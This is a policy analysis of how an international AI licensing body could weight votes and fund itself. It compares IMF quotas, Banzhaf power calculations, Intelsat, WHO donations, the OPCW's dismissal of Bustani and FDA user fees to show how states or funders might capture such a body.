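In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double quotas and move about 6 per cent of them to emerging economies. The US government supported the reform, but American law requires Congress to approve any change in the US quota. Congress took more than five years to do so, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*, and the IMF kept postponing the deadline for members to consent. On 17 December 2015 IMF staff proposed another six-month extension (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas Under the Fourteenth*, 2015), and Congress approved the reform the next day. It took effect on 26 January 2016. Congress had delayed a reform that lowered the US share of the votes only from about 16.7 to 16.5 per cent and left the US veto intact.

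The next increase avoided the dispute over shares because every quota was to grow in the same proportion. The IMF (2023) announced that in December 2023 its governors had raised quotas by half, to SDR 715.7 billion (about $960 billion), with 92.86 per cent of the votes in favour. Tran points out in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* that this left the harder question of redistribution for later. The United States had made any shift in shares conditional on China "respecting the roles and norms of the IMF", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2023* (2023).

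Even an increase that redistributes nothing has stalled. It cannot take effect until members with 85 per cent of the quotas consent in writing (IMF, 2025), so it too depends on Congress. The IMF originally aimed for November 2024 but has extended the consent period several times, most recently in May 2026, when it set a deadline of 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas under the Sixteenth*, 2026). The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in April that she was optimistic about Congress (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, 2026). In mid-October the US Treasury was still asking Congress to approve the increase, and it wanted any later shift in shares to follow a new formula (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, 2026).

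The governors had asked for proposals on redistribution, possibly with a new formula, by June 2025. By April 2026, members had a set of guiding principles instead (IMF, 2026). The principles commit them to work on a formula, avoid excessive change in any member's share in a single review, and carry out agreed reforms promptly. Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) noted that the United States had still not ratified the 2023 increase when the chair of the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed this text.

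The members openly gave the United States its veto, so the veto itself is not capture. US informal influence over loans is a separate matter. But the veto lets one legislature preserve an old distribution of votes long after the world economy has changed. Such delays would harm a licensing body more, because the ranking of AI powers can change within a year or two.

### Measuring voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. From 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of the European Economic Community. The other five members had two or four each, and a decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

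The Banzhaf index, which owes its name to the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote does matter. The calculation has three steps:

1. List every possible coalition, meaning every set of members that might vote yes, and mark those with enough votes to win.
2. In each winning coalition, find the critical members, those without whom it would lose.
3. Divide the number of times a member is critical by the total for all members.

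In symbols, if member *i* is critical in η*ᵢ* coalitions, its index is η*ᵢ* divided by the sum of η over all members.

The example body has five members, so there are 2⁵ = 32 coalitions, including the empty one. A has 40 per cent of the votes, B has 30, and C, D and E have 10 each. If a decision takes 51 per cent, 13 coalitions win:

| Winning coalition | How many | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
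| A and B | 1 | A and B |
| A, B and one of C, D, E | 3 | A and B |
| A, B and two of C, D, E | 3 | A |
| All five members | 1 | none |
| A and two of C, D, E | 3 | all three members |
| A, C, D and E | 1 | A |
| B, C, D and E | 1 | all four members |

A is critical 11 times, B five times, and C, D and E three times each, which makes 25 in all. A therefore has 11/25 of the power, or 44 per cent, B has 20 per cent, and the others have 12 per cent each. The same count under other rules gives these results:

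| Votes needed | A | B | C, D and E (each) | Winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 44.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 13 |
| Two-thirds | 47.4% | 36.8% | 5.3% | 9 |
| 85% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 4 |
| 51%, plus three of the five members | 38.5% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 12 |

Raising the threshold from 51 per cent to two-thirds more than halves the small members' power here, though people often think a two-thirds majority protects them. A and B can still pass anything together, but B, C, D and E can no longer overrule A, as they could at 51 per cent.

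At 85 per cent, A and B each have a veto. C, D and E have a larger share of power than before, but only because any two of them can now block a decision together. Only four coalitions can win, so the body would struggle to decide anything.

The last row is a double majority, which requires a majority of both weighted votes and members to pass a decision. A and B can no longer pass a decision alone. By this measure, B's 30 votes are now worth no more than C's ten, so B's government would probably object during the negotiations.

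### What studies of the IMF find

Petróczy finds that under a simple majority rule, the United States has 23.26 per cent of the Banzhaf power with 16.49 per cent of the votes. The other large members have a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. In Petróczy's summary of earlier work, Dennis Leech and Robert Leech found in 2006 that returning to the original level of basic votes would help poorer countries but still leave the United States with outsized power. Jonathan Strand and David Rapkin tested hypothetical regional blocs in 2005 and found that the United States stayed dominant in nearly every case, though a united Europe could rival it.

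Petróczy then varied the threshold between 50 and 87 per cent to see where power matches votes most closely. The match is closest at 58 or 59 per cent, where the United States has about 17 per cent of the power. The drawback is that only 23 to 26 per cent of coalitions can win at those thresholds, compared with about half under a simple majority.

Changing the threshold avoids renegotiating the weights, which is very hard. But a perfect match between members' power and their votes is only worth having if the votes are distributed fairly. The method also needs many members. In the example body, every threshold from 51 to 60 per cent produces the same winning coalitions, so moving the threshold within that range would not change any member's power.

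The index is also a poor measure of veto power. With an 85 per cent threshold, the United States has only 2.90 per cent of the power, the same as Japan, China and Germany, even though it is the only member that can block a decision alone. The four score equally because almost every winning coalition contains all of the largest members and would fail if any one of them left. A better measure of blocking power, proposed by the sociologist James Coleman in 1971, is the share of winning coalitions that would fail if a given member left. In the example body with an 85 per cent threshold, that share is 100 per cent for A and B and 50 per cent for C.

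#### Preferences and alliances

The main objection to the Banzhaf index is that it treats every coalition as equally likely, as if members tossed coins to decide how to vote. In an example from Petróczy, one member has 20 per cent of the votes, 200 small members share the rest, and a simple majority decides. The large member's Banzhaf index is 97.74 per cent, because the small members' random votes nearly cancel out and the large member's vote almost always settles the result. The same member's Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a member tips a coalition into a majority when members join in random order, is 24.88 per cent. Petróczy prefers Banzhaf for the IMF, citing evidence that Shapley–Shubik understates the largest member's influence in real bodies. Because the two indices can differ this much, designers shouldn't rely on just one without asking how members would really vote.

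Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues, whose work Petróczy also reviews, built alliances into the calculation by giving more weight to coalitions of countries with close political, economic or regional ties. They studied the IMF's Executive Board, where most members share a director with other countries. At an 85 per cent threshold, the Netherlands' group had more power by their measure than the United States, a result no standard index would give.

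Alliances matter in the example body too. If C depends on A for chips and always votes with it, the two act as one member with 50 per cent of the votes. At a 51 per cent threshold, nothing can pass without them, and they need only one other member to win. Their joint index is 70 per cent, although their separate figures add up to only 56. The double majority doesn't change this, because A, C and any third member satisfy both tests.

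The index does have one advantage over a study of preferences. It does not depend on members' current preferences, which matters because alliances change and a treaty may last for fifty years. Designers can use it to find a flaw such as Luxembourg's useless vote before anyone signs. They could calculate it first assuming that members vote independently, then assuming that they vote in the most likely blocs, and reject any rule that gives one bloc control in both cases.

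### What should AI votes be weighted by?

**Computing power** is the measure most closely tied to frontier AI, so it would give most of the votes to the states whose firms the body regulates. Each new data centre would give them more. The worst problem is that a state that controls chip exports could reduce a rival's votes by refusing to sell it chips. One advantage is that if the body counted only hardware open to its inspectors, governments would have a reason to declare what they have.

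**GDP** is harder to inflate quickly because many people outside government check it, so states contest how it is measured instead. The American economy is larger than China's at market exchange rates but smaller when the figures are adjusted for China's lower prices. The IMF formula blends the two methods. The choice of method also affects the formula's openness measure, which counts trade between countries that share the euro as foreign trade and so raises those countries' shares.

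Basing votes on **contributions** to the budget would let members buy votes, though it would obviously appeal to the states that pay. In the example body, A would pay $80 million of the $200 million budget and hold 40 per cent of the votes. If A paid another $45 million and the other members paid the same as before, A would have 51 per cent and could pass any ordinary decision alone. A frontier data centre costs far more than that. If votes depend on contributions at all, they should be based on a fixed scale of dues, and extra payments should not count.

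**Population** best reflects how many people a dangerous system could harm. Governments supply the figures, and some are old (India last completed a census in 2011), but large fraud would be hard to hide. The US government would almost certainly refuse to weight votes this way, because the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, while India and China together have over a third.

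A reasonable compromise is to divide a large share of the votes, perhaps a third, equally among member states and allocate the rest by GDP averaged over several years. Using GDP would favor rich states with no special knowledge of AI, but it could allow Germany or Japan to counterbalance the two leaders. Population could still be one of the two tests in a double majority, without determining each state's voting weight.

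### Intelsat's votes and a proposal to copy them

Intelsat weighted its members' votes by their use of a new technology, communications satellites. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to build and run a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.

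Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes. The count also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, and calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share further. Weighting votes in an AI licensing body by usage would probably lead to similar arguments about what to include.

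The founders limited this advantage in two ways:

- Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent together, so at least some Europeans had to agree.
- On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Europe could then delay a decision but not stop it for good, while the United States still needed some allies.

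New members together could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, which kept the American share above half. But the United States had promised to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. The American company that had managed the satellites also had to hand over that work by 1979.

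This is encouraging evidence that a dominant founder can accept a smaller share later, if it commits to new talks before it gets used to its position. But Washington had strong reasons to compromise. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed foreign governments to allow the ground stations. Intelsat also sold a service to its members and didn't regulate anyone. Its heavy users had a stake in making the system work well, while those of frontier AI benefit from cheap, quick licences.

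A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the model into a draft treaty for a joint project, with votes based on each member's investment. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the American Banzhaf index would be 100 per cent and everyone else's zero. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders proposed in the note, the United States could block a major decision alone, and so could any four of the other founders together.

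The note, a self-described work in progress, gives the United States a majority on the grounds that Washington would probably not join otherwise. That may be right, but in a licensing body the split between ordinary and major decisions would leave too much to one state, because an ordinary majority could approve hundreds of licences before any major decision came to a vote.

Companies could also buy shares in the project, but only countries would vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on offer to later investors and those votes were not counted, the American share of the vote would rise from 52 per cent to 67.5 per cent (52 out of 77). That would satisfy the two-thirds rule for votes, though not the rule for founders. A treaty of this kind should therefore fix vote shares separately from investments.

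### Forcing a licence through

In the example body with a 51 per cent threshold, A and B can together approve any model, even if all the other members object. A cap on votes like Intelsat's would not prevent this, because it would not reduce A's 40 per cent share. Caps stop one state from dominating alone, and they matter most where voting weights can grow, as they would if they were based on computing power.

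A double majority guards against this danger better. Rapkin and Strand proposed one for the IMF in 2006, and the Council of the European Union has used one since 2014. A typical EU decision needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. In the example body, A and B would also need the support of C, D or E.

A head count is weak if small states' votes can be bought. Critics long accused Japan of using foreign aid to win support from small states in the International Whaling Commission, which gives each member one vote. If A can buy C's support with chips, a double majority of three out of five achieves little. A stronger rule would require a majority of the members that have no licensees. A and B would then have to persuade two of C, D and E, because the AI powers' own votes would not count towards that majority.

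### Blocking a licence, or its withdrawal

A state may want to keep a foreign competitor out of the market, or to protect its own firm from losing a licence. With a 51 per cent threshold, A can do either with the help of any one small member. Raising the threshold or requiring a double majority makes this easier, because every extra condition gives opponents another way to stop a decision.

Recusal, under which a state with a direct interest does not vote, seems a natural remedy, but it can cause serious problems depending on how the threshold is set. Suppose A cannot vote on its own firm's licence, which leaves 60 votes. If a decision still takes 51 of the original 100 votes, all four remaining members must agree. If it takes 51 per cent of the remaining votes, B, A's main rival, needs only one partner, while C, D and E together hold exactly half and fall just short, so B can veto licences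 for A's firms.

It would be better to give each member one vote on individual licences and keep the weights for other business. With A recused, C, D and E could outvote B. Better still, every state that hosts a competing licensee could stand aside. This would also stop A and B from quietly agreeing to approve each other's firms, which recusing only the home state would not do. C, D and E would then decide by two votes to one. The leading states would strongly resist this, and might accept it only if the three had to choose between recommendations from the body's examiners.

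The treaty must also define a home state broadly. A firm could register in E, train its models in B and belong to investors in A. All three states would have an interest in the decision, but a rule based on registration alone would let A vote. Under certification, the applicant is the state itself, so there is less room for dispute about which state is the home state.

Powerful states have a poor record of recusing themselves. The UN Charter says that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but members have seldom followed this rule since 1960. They can avoid it by denying that a matter is a "dispute". A licensing body's rule should not leave any such judgement to the board. When an application arrives, the secretariat would list the states with an interest in it, and the chair would not count their votes.

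Different thresholds for different decisions can also help. A short suspension of a suspect model could require only two votes, while a permanent withdrawal could require a full majority. To stop B from harassing A's firms, the suspension could lapse after 30 days unless the examiners found evidence of danger. The World Trade Organization has a useful precedent for refusals. A losing state could once block a trade panel's report, but since 1995 reports have taken effect unless every member rejects them. An examiner's finding could likewise stand unless a large majority of the board overturned it.

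### Freezing the rules

The American veto at the IMF is mainly a power to block rule changes. The United States can keep the other members from changing the quotas, but it cannot use the veto to pass anything. The two vetoes that Scher and colleagues propose for the United States and China would have a similar effect. Requiring a double majority would not remove the veto. Amendments to the IMF's own treaty already need three-fifths of the members as well as 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States can still block them.

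The simplest safeguard is to set the threshold for amendments low enough that no one member can block them. In the example body, that means no more than 60 per cent of the votes, because A has 40. The EU instead normally requires a group blocking a decision to include at least four states, however large their populations.

A licensing body could reweight votes automatically every five years unless a majority of members voted to postpone the change. The IMF must review quotas at least that often, but it need not change them, and any change needs 85 per cent of the vote. The EU does something similar to automatic reweighting when it updates the population figures used in its voting each year without a new treaty. The IMF already applies a lower threshold to some decisions. Extending the deadline for members to consent to the 2023 quota increase took only a majority of the votes cast, according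 to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*.

Automatic changes still need checking, because taking votes from a member can make it stronger. Dietrich Fischer and Andrew Schotter proved in 1978 that no weighted voting system with at least seven members is immune to this, as Petróczy recounts. It can also happen in smaller bodies. Suppose that a review cuts A from 40 to 39 per cent and B from 30 to 22, and raises C, D and E from 10 to 13 each. At a 51 per cent threshold, A can now win with any one partner, and only all four others together can defeat it. A's Banzhaf index rises from 44 to 64 per cent, while C's falls from 12 to 9 despite its extra votes. The secretariat should publish this calculation before any new weights take effect.

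Some rules should be harder to change than others. If A and B could amend the treaty with C's help, they could start by abolishing recusal. It makes sense to let a modest majority adjust the vote weights and the computing threshold for licences, since these will go out of date quickly. Weakening the double majority or the recusal rule should require the consent of most members without licensees.

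## Paying for the body

A state or firm that funds a licensing body can influence it without winning a vote. The example body needs $200 million a year for examiners, computers and travel. If one funder can withhold a large part of that, the director has to consider how that funder will react to each difficult decision, even when nobody has made a threat.

Members of international organisations usually pay assessed contributions, which are dues set by an agreed scale. Some also make voluntary contributions, many of them earmarked for a purpose the donor chooses. A licensing body could also charge its licensees fees, or be funded partly by the investment income from an endowment or by a levy on some activity, such as buying AI chips.

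| Source | Who can withhold it | How fast | What withholding could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | A member's government or legislature | Within months, when the yearly payment falls due | A new director, or the end of an inquiry |
| Unearmarked gifts | The donor | At the next pledge | Goodwill towards the donor's firms |
| Earmarked gifts | The donor | When the current grant ends | The choice of which dangers the staff study |
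| Licence fees | Licensees | At the next invoice | Quicker or gentler reviews |
| Endowment | The founders | Only before they pay in | Favourable terms in the treaty |
| Levy | The states that collect it | At the next collection | An exemption for a national firm |

### Late dues

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, more than any other member. It is also the agency's largest voluntary donor, and in the early 2020s it gave roughly $95 million a year on top of its dues.

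The United States has used this position at least once. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. The American delegation walked out, and Washington suspended its payments until the agency confirmed in 1983 that Israel could still take part fully. In September 2025 Iran sought a conference resolution against attacks on nuclear sites. Its deputy nuclear chief, Behrouz Kamalvandi, accused Washington of threatening to cut the agency's funding over the resolution, according to TVC News. Iran then put off the vote. Kamalvandi was not a neutral source, but diplomats gave reporters a similar account.

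States sometimes pay late without intending it as a threat. Since the early 1980s the United States has paid many of its dues about nine months late because of the way Congress times its budget. Routine delays like this make deliberate pressure harder to recognise, since staff can't tell in March whether the money is just late or the government is withholding it to win a concession.

### Earmarked money at the World Health Organization

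The World Health Organization (WHO) is the best-known example of a body that depends on donations. Its revenue in 2025 was $3.1 billion, of which 83 per cent was voluntary, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Donors earmarked all but 8 per cent of the $2.5 billion in voluntary money that supported its main programme. That 8 per cent was either flexible or tied only to a broad theme.

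A few donors give most of it. Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO donors in 2023* lists these as the largest voluntary contributors that year:

| Donor | Contribution in 2023 |
|---|---|
| United States | $368 million |
| Gates Foundation | $356 million |
| Gavi, a vaccine alliance | $260 million |
| Germany | $229 million |
| United Kingdom | $190 million |
| European Commission | $189 million |

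Together these six gave 58 per cent of the $2.75 billion total. The Gates Foundation is also a founding donor of Gavi, so its influence probably extends beyond its own line in the table.

The foundation made 640 grants to the WHO between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion in total, and almost 60 per cent of the money went to polio, according to research described in BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*. Non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes, cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide but received less than 1 per cent of the money. The researchers put much of the blame on member states, which for four decades did not raise their dues in line with the WHO's needs.

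This is a borderline case under the earlier test for capture. The spending leans in one direction year after year, as the foundation intended. But fighting polio is part of the WHO's purpose, the members accepted the money, and nobody has shown that the WHO changed a scientific finding to please the donor. It is better described as a donor choosing the priorities. In a licensing body, though, that could be enough to protect a firm. If A paid for ten examiners on condition that they studied only biological weapons, a licensee in A with a weak record on cyberattacks would get an easier review even though every examiner had acted properly.

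Governments can refuse private donations. Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* argues that private actors take part in international organisations only as long as states let them. Developing states led the campaign for the WHO's rules on dealing with companies, foundations and other private bodies, partly because they feared the influence of private donors. States do have this formal power, but if they refuse a gift they may have to provide the money themselves, and WHO members have been slow to do that.

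In 2022, WHO's member states agreed to raise their dues to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31, compared with 16 per cent of the budget in 2020–21, and in May 2025 they approved the second of two 20 per cent increases (WHO (2025)). They are due to decide on the next increase in May 2027.

The plan would give donors less say but make the WHO more dependent on its largest dues payer. In 2020–21, the United States owed about 22 per cent of all dues, and its share came to about 3.5 per cent of the budget. When dues cover half the core budget, a member with that share of dues will owe 11 per cent of the core budget.

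#### The American withdrawal

President Trump announced on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO. The United States stopped paying during the one-year notice period and declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025) reported that the country had provided 18 per cent of the WHO's funding.

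The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, or 21 per cent. The cut was only partly due to the US withdrawal, which worsened a wider financial crisis, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* that even the smaller budget was 10 per cent short in May 2026. By mid-March 2,507 people had left, about half because the WHO had abolished their posts, and it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-year. Its contingency fund for outbreaks held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million, in the month that a serious Ebola outbreak became an international emergency.

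In its official statement, the United States cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its "inability to demonstrate independence from the inappropriate political influence of WHO member states" as reasons for leaving. So the largest funder left partly because it believed that others had captured the organisation. There is little sign that leaving won it any particular decision. But a state that prefers a weak regulator can benefit from leaving without winning a concession. If A left the example body and a quarter of the examiners lost their jobs, A's firms would face less scrutiny abroad whatever the remaining members decided.

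The notice period gave the WHO a year to plan, but the United States still did not pay its dues. It had accepted in 1948 that it must pay them before leaving. It owed $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*.

### How a funder removed José Bustani

The clearest case of a funder getting its way comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. In May 2000, a year early, its members reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005.

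The United States asked Bustani to resign in February 2002, and he refused. It paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's yearly budget of about $60 million (Southeast Missourian (2002)), or roughly $13 million. An OPCW official said that Washington had implicitly threatened not to pay the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed (Brugger (2002), *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*).

There were two votes:

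1. On 21 March the OPCW's Executive Council voted on an American motion of no confidence. It got 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of all council members.
2. On 22 April a special session of all the member states voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. This time the motion needed only two-thirds of those voting yes or no, and it got 87 per cent.

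The motion to dismiss Bustani passed because abstentions did not count toward the two-thirds majority it needed. The 48 states that voted for it were slightly less than half of those present with a vote and only a third of the 145 members. Another 15 of the 113 states represented at the session could not vote because they were too far behind on their dues, according to a 2005 Associated Press report in the Sun Journal. Even if all 15 had voted no, the motion would still have passed with 48 of 70 votes, just over two-thirds.

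On 15 May, about three weeks after the vote, the OPCW announced that the United States had paid its annual dues in full, according to the Acronym Institute.

Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review the dismissal because it was a political decision. The judges disagreed and set the dismissal aside in July 2003. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* holds that members may not dismiss the head of an organisation at will, because that would leave international officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Dismissal might be lawful for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, and the stated reason for dismissing him, a lack of confidence in him, was extremely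 vague.

The tribunal awarded Bustani his remaining salary, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. The OPCW had to pay, so the cost fell on all its members. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had another director-general by then. The judges did not rule on his claim about the funding threat because they had found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds.

#### Was it capture?

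Washington had a case against Bustani. Its representative, Donald Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, accused him of deficit spending, poor financial management and disdain for the Executive Council. Mahley also read out a private offer Bustani had made that month to give the deputy's post to an American "freely chosen by the United States". The offer damages Bustani's claim to have defended the independence of his office. A minister told Parliament that in February 2001 Britain and other large contributors had also criticised Bustani's cuts to inspections (Hansard 2002).

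But the OPCW's financial troubles outlasted Bustani. Months after he left, its council still could not agree on a 2003 budget, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Fails to Agree on Budget, Russian Request for Extension*. Former officials also described another motive for removing him. Bustani was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors to Baghdad while the American government was making its case for war. Avis Bohlen, a deputy to John Bolton, who led the American campaign against Bustani, told the Associated Press that this initiative made Bolton decide Bustani had to go. Bolton had called Iraq "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities.

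The means of pressure are fairly clear, since a funder demanded a dismissal, left the payment of its dues in doubt during the vote and paid soon afterwards. But the dismissal was a single decision, so it does not show repeated influence. Bustani did allege other pressure, saying that Bolton had wanted him to overlook some inspection results from American sites and that he had refused. If his successors regularly did such favours, that would be capture, but the dismissal alone does not prove that they did.

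The best objection to this verdict is that one dismissal can affect many later decisions. Later directors of similar bodies know what happened to Bustani, and a director who avoids trouble in advance leaves no evidence of having done so. An AI licensing body should therefore fix the rules for dismissal in its treaty. Two-thirds of all members, not just of those voting, should have to agree, and the director should stay in office until an independent panel has heard the charges. The panel would need a short deadline, because an incompetent or corrupt director could do serious harm in the meantime.

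### What drug regulators show about fees

Fees would free a licensing body from some of this government pressure, but the firms it examines would pay them. Drug regulators have been funded this way for decades. A 2022 investigation by Maryanne Demasi in the medical journal *BMJ* put the industry's share of the budget at 65 per cent for drug regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 89 per cent at the European Medicines Agency and 96 per cent at Australia's regulator.

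The FDA began charging drug companies for reviews under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies had complained for years about slow reviews. Under the law, they would pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the FDA would aim to answer most applications by a fixed deadline, now about ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. A company owes the fee, which now exceeds $4 million for a major application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

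A 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office found that the typical approval time for standard new drugs had roughly halved since 1993. The share of new drugs that later left the market for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years before the fees began to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after. Those shares were six and nine drugs respectively, too few to show whether the fees affected safety.

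Larger studies disagree about whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects, but Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, in a study of the same law that year, did not find that faster reviews reduced safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, the harm comes mostly from the deadlines the industry got in return for its money, and a licensing body could charge fees without promising any deadlines.

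Defenders say the fees pay for capacity, and that slow reviews also kill people. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. An AI licensing body without money would have too few examiners and would have to rely on the applicants' own tests, which would also suit the industry.

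The argument for capacity is strong, but it only partly applies to AI. When a drug arrives late, identifiable patients go without treatment, while the benefit of getting a frontier model a few months sooner is much harder to estimate. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it, whereas the worst AI accidents could harm people who never used the system.

The number of firms also matters. A single application fee is well under 1 per cent of what the FDA collects from drug companies each year, so no reviewer needs to worry about losing one applicant. In the example body, if four licensees pay half the budget equally, each pays $25 million, or 12.5 per cent of the total. If an examiner costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and travel, a refusal that drove one licensee out of business would cost the body the funding for 100 examiners. Staff would know this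 when deciding whether to recommend a refusal.

Companies can also bargain as a group. The American law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. Until 2002, the terms barred the agency from spending fee money on watching for side effects after approval.

Under certification, the same problem would arise at the national level. In one European procedure, a drug company chooses which country's agency leads the review, and that agency earns a fee for the work. If AI developers could choose their regulator this way, national regulators would have reason to compete for their business by being quick and easy to deal with. The international body should check how a regulator earns its money before certifying it.

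### An endowment or a levy

An endowment is the hardest kind of funding to take back, but the example body would need $5 billion at the start to spend $200 million a year without running the fund down, assuming it earned 4 per cent above inflation. A $1 billion fund would yield $40 million a year, enough for 160 examiners at the same cost per examiner. The founders could still demand favours in the treaty before they paid in. The fund also could not hold an ordinary portfolio of world shares, because that would give the body a stake in its own licensees and their suppliers.

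A levy spreads the cost across an industry. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, already collect money this way. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year contribute in proportion to the amount, and their governments report the figures. A 0.1% levy on chip sales of $200 billion would cover the example body's budget. No licensee could reduce its payment by complaining about an examiner. But the body's income would grow with the industry, so its managers might be reluctant to recommend anything that slowed that growth. A government could also put pressure on the body by withholding the money it collects or underreporting sales.

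### Protecting the budget

#### Ceilings and reserves

A ceiling on dues limits the share that any one member pays. The United Nations lowered its ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent in 2000 because the US Congress had refused to pay much of America's debt until the US share was cut. Other members had to pay more, and the media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover a gap in the first year.

In the example body, A owes 40 per cent of the budget and B owes 30. A ceiling of 22 per cent would apply to both, and somebody has to make up the difference:

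| Rule | Total budget | A | B | C, D and E (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $200 million | $80 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| 22% ceiling, same budget | $200 million | $44 million | $44 million | $37.3 million |
| 22% ceiling, C, D and E pay no more than before | $107 million | $23.6 million | $23.6 million | $20 million |

If the budget stays the same, the members without licensees pay almost twice as much to supervise other countries' firms. If they refuse, the budget falls by nearly half, because A's and B's 22 per cent is now a share of a smaller total. Additional members would reduce the effect, but most would be poorer than A and B. A levy or pooled licence fees could fill the gap more fairly, because the industry that creates the risk would pay.

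A reserve lasts longer with a ceiling. If A stops paying, a reserve of $40 million can replace its $80 million share for six months. The ceiling cuts that share to $44 million, which the same reserve can replace for nearly eleven months. If A habitually paid nine months late, as the United States does, the reserve would run out every year without the ceiling but would just about last with it.

A reserve of this size can prevent a crisis in the weeks before a particular decision, when a threat to withhold funds is most useful. But it would run out before a determined government gave in. Congress, for example, took more than five years to approve the IMF's 2010 reform. Members also have to refill the reserve, as the state of the WHO's contingency fund shows, and the treaty should require them to do so before they can spend on anything new.

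#### Paying ahead

Multi-year assessments fix each member's dues for several years, so that A can't reopen the scale whenever it dislikes a decision, but they don't oblige A's legislature to pay. A legislature can even cancel money it has already approved, as Congress did in 2025 with about $1.1 billion for American public broadcasting, which it used to fund two years ahead. The body can count on the money only once it is in the body's own account. A reasonable rule would require leading states to pay one year's dues into the reserve when they join, and to lose that deposit if they leave without the agreed notice. A government that is ready to leave may well accept the loss, but the deposit would cover part of the damage.

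#### Keeping gifts away from licensing

A ban on earmarking donations for licensing work would stop donors from choosing which firms or dangers the examiners look at. Dues, pooled fees and income from any endowment would pay for all tests, inspections and inquiries, and donors could support other work, such as training officials from poorer states. However, a strict ban would have delayed the IAEA's monitoring of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which most members wanted and which relied at first on voluntary contributions. To avoid such delays, a licensing body could allow gifts for urgent inspections if several states without licensees agreed and the donor had no say over staff or methods.

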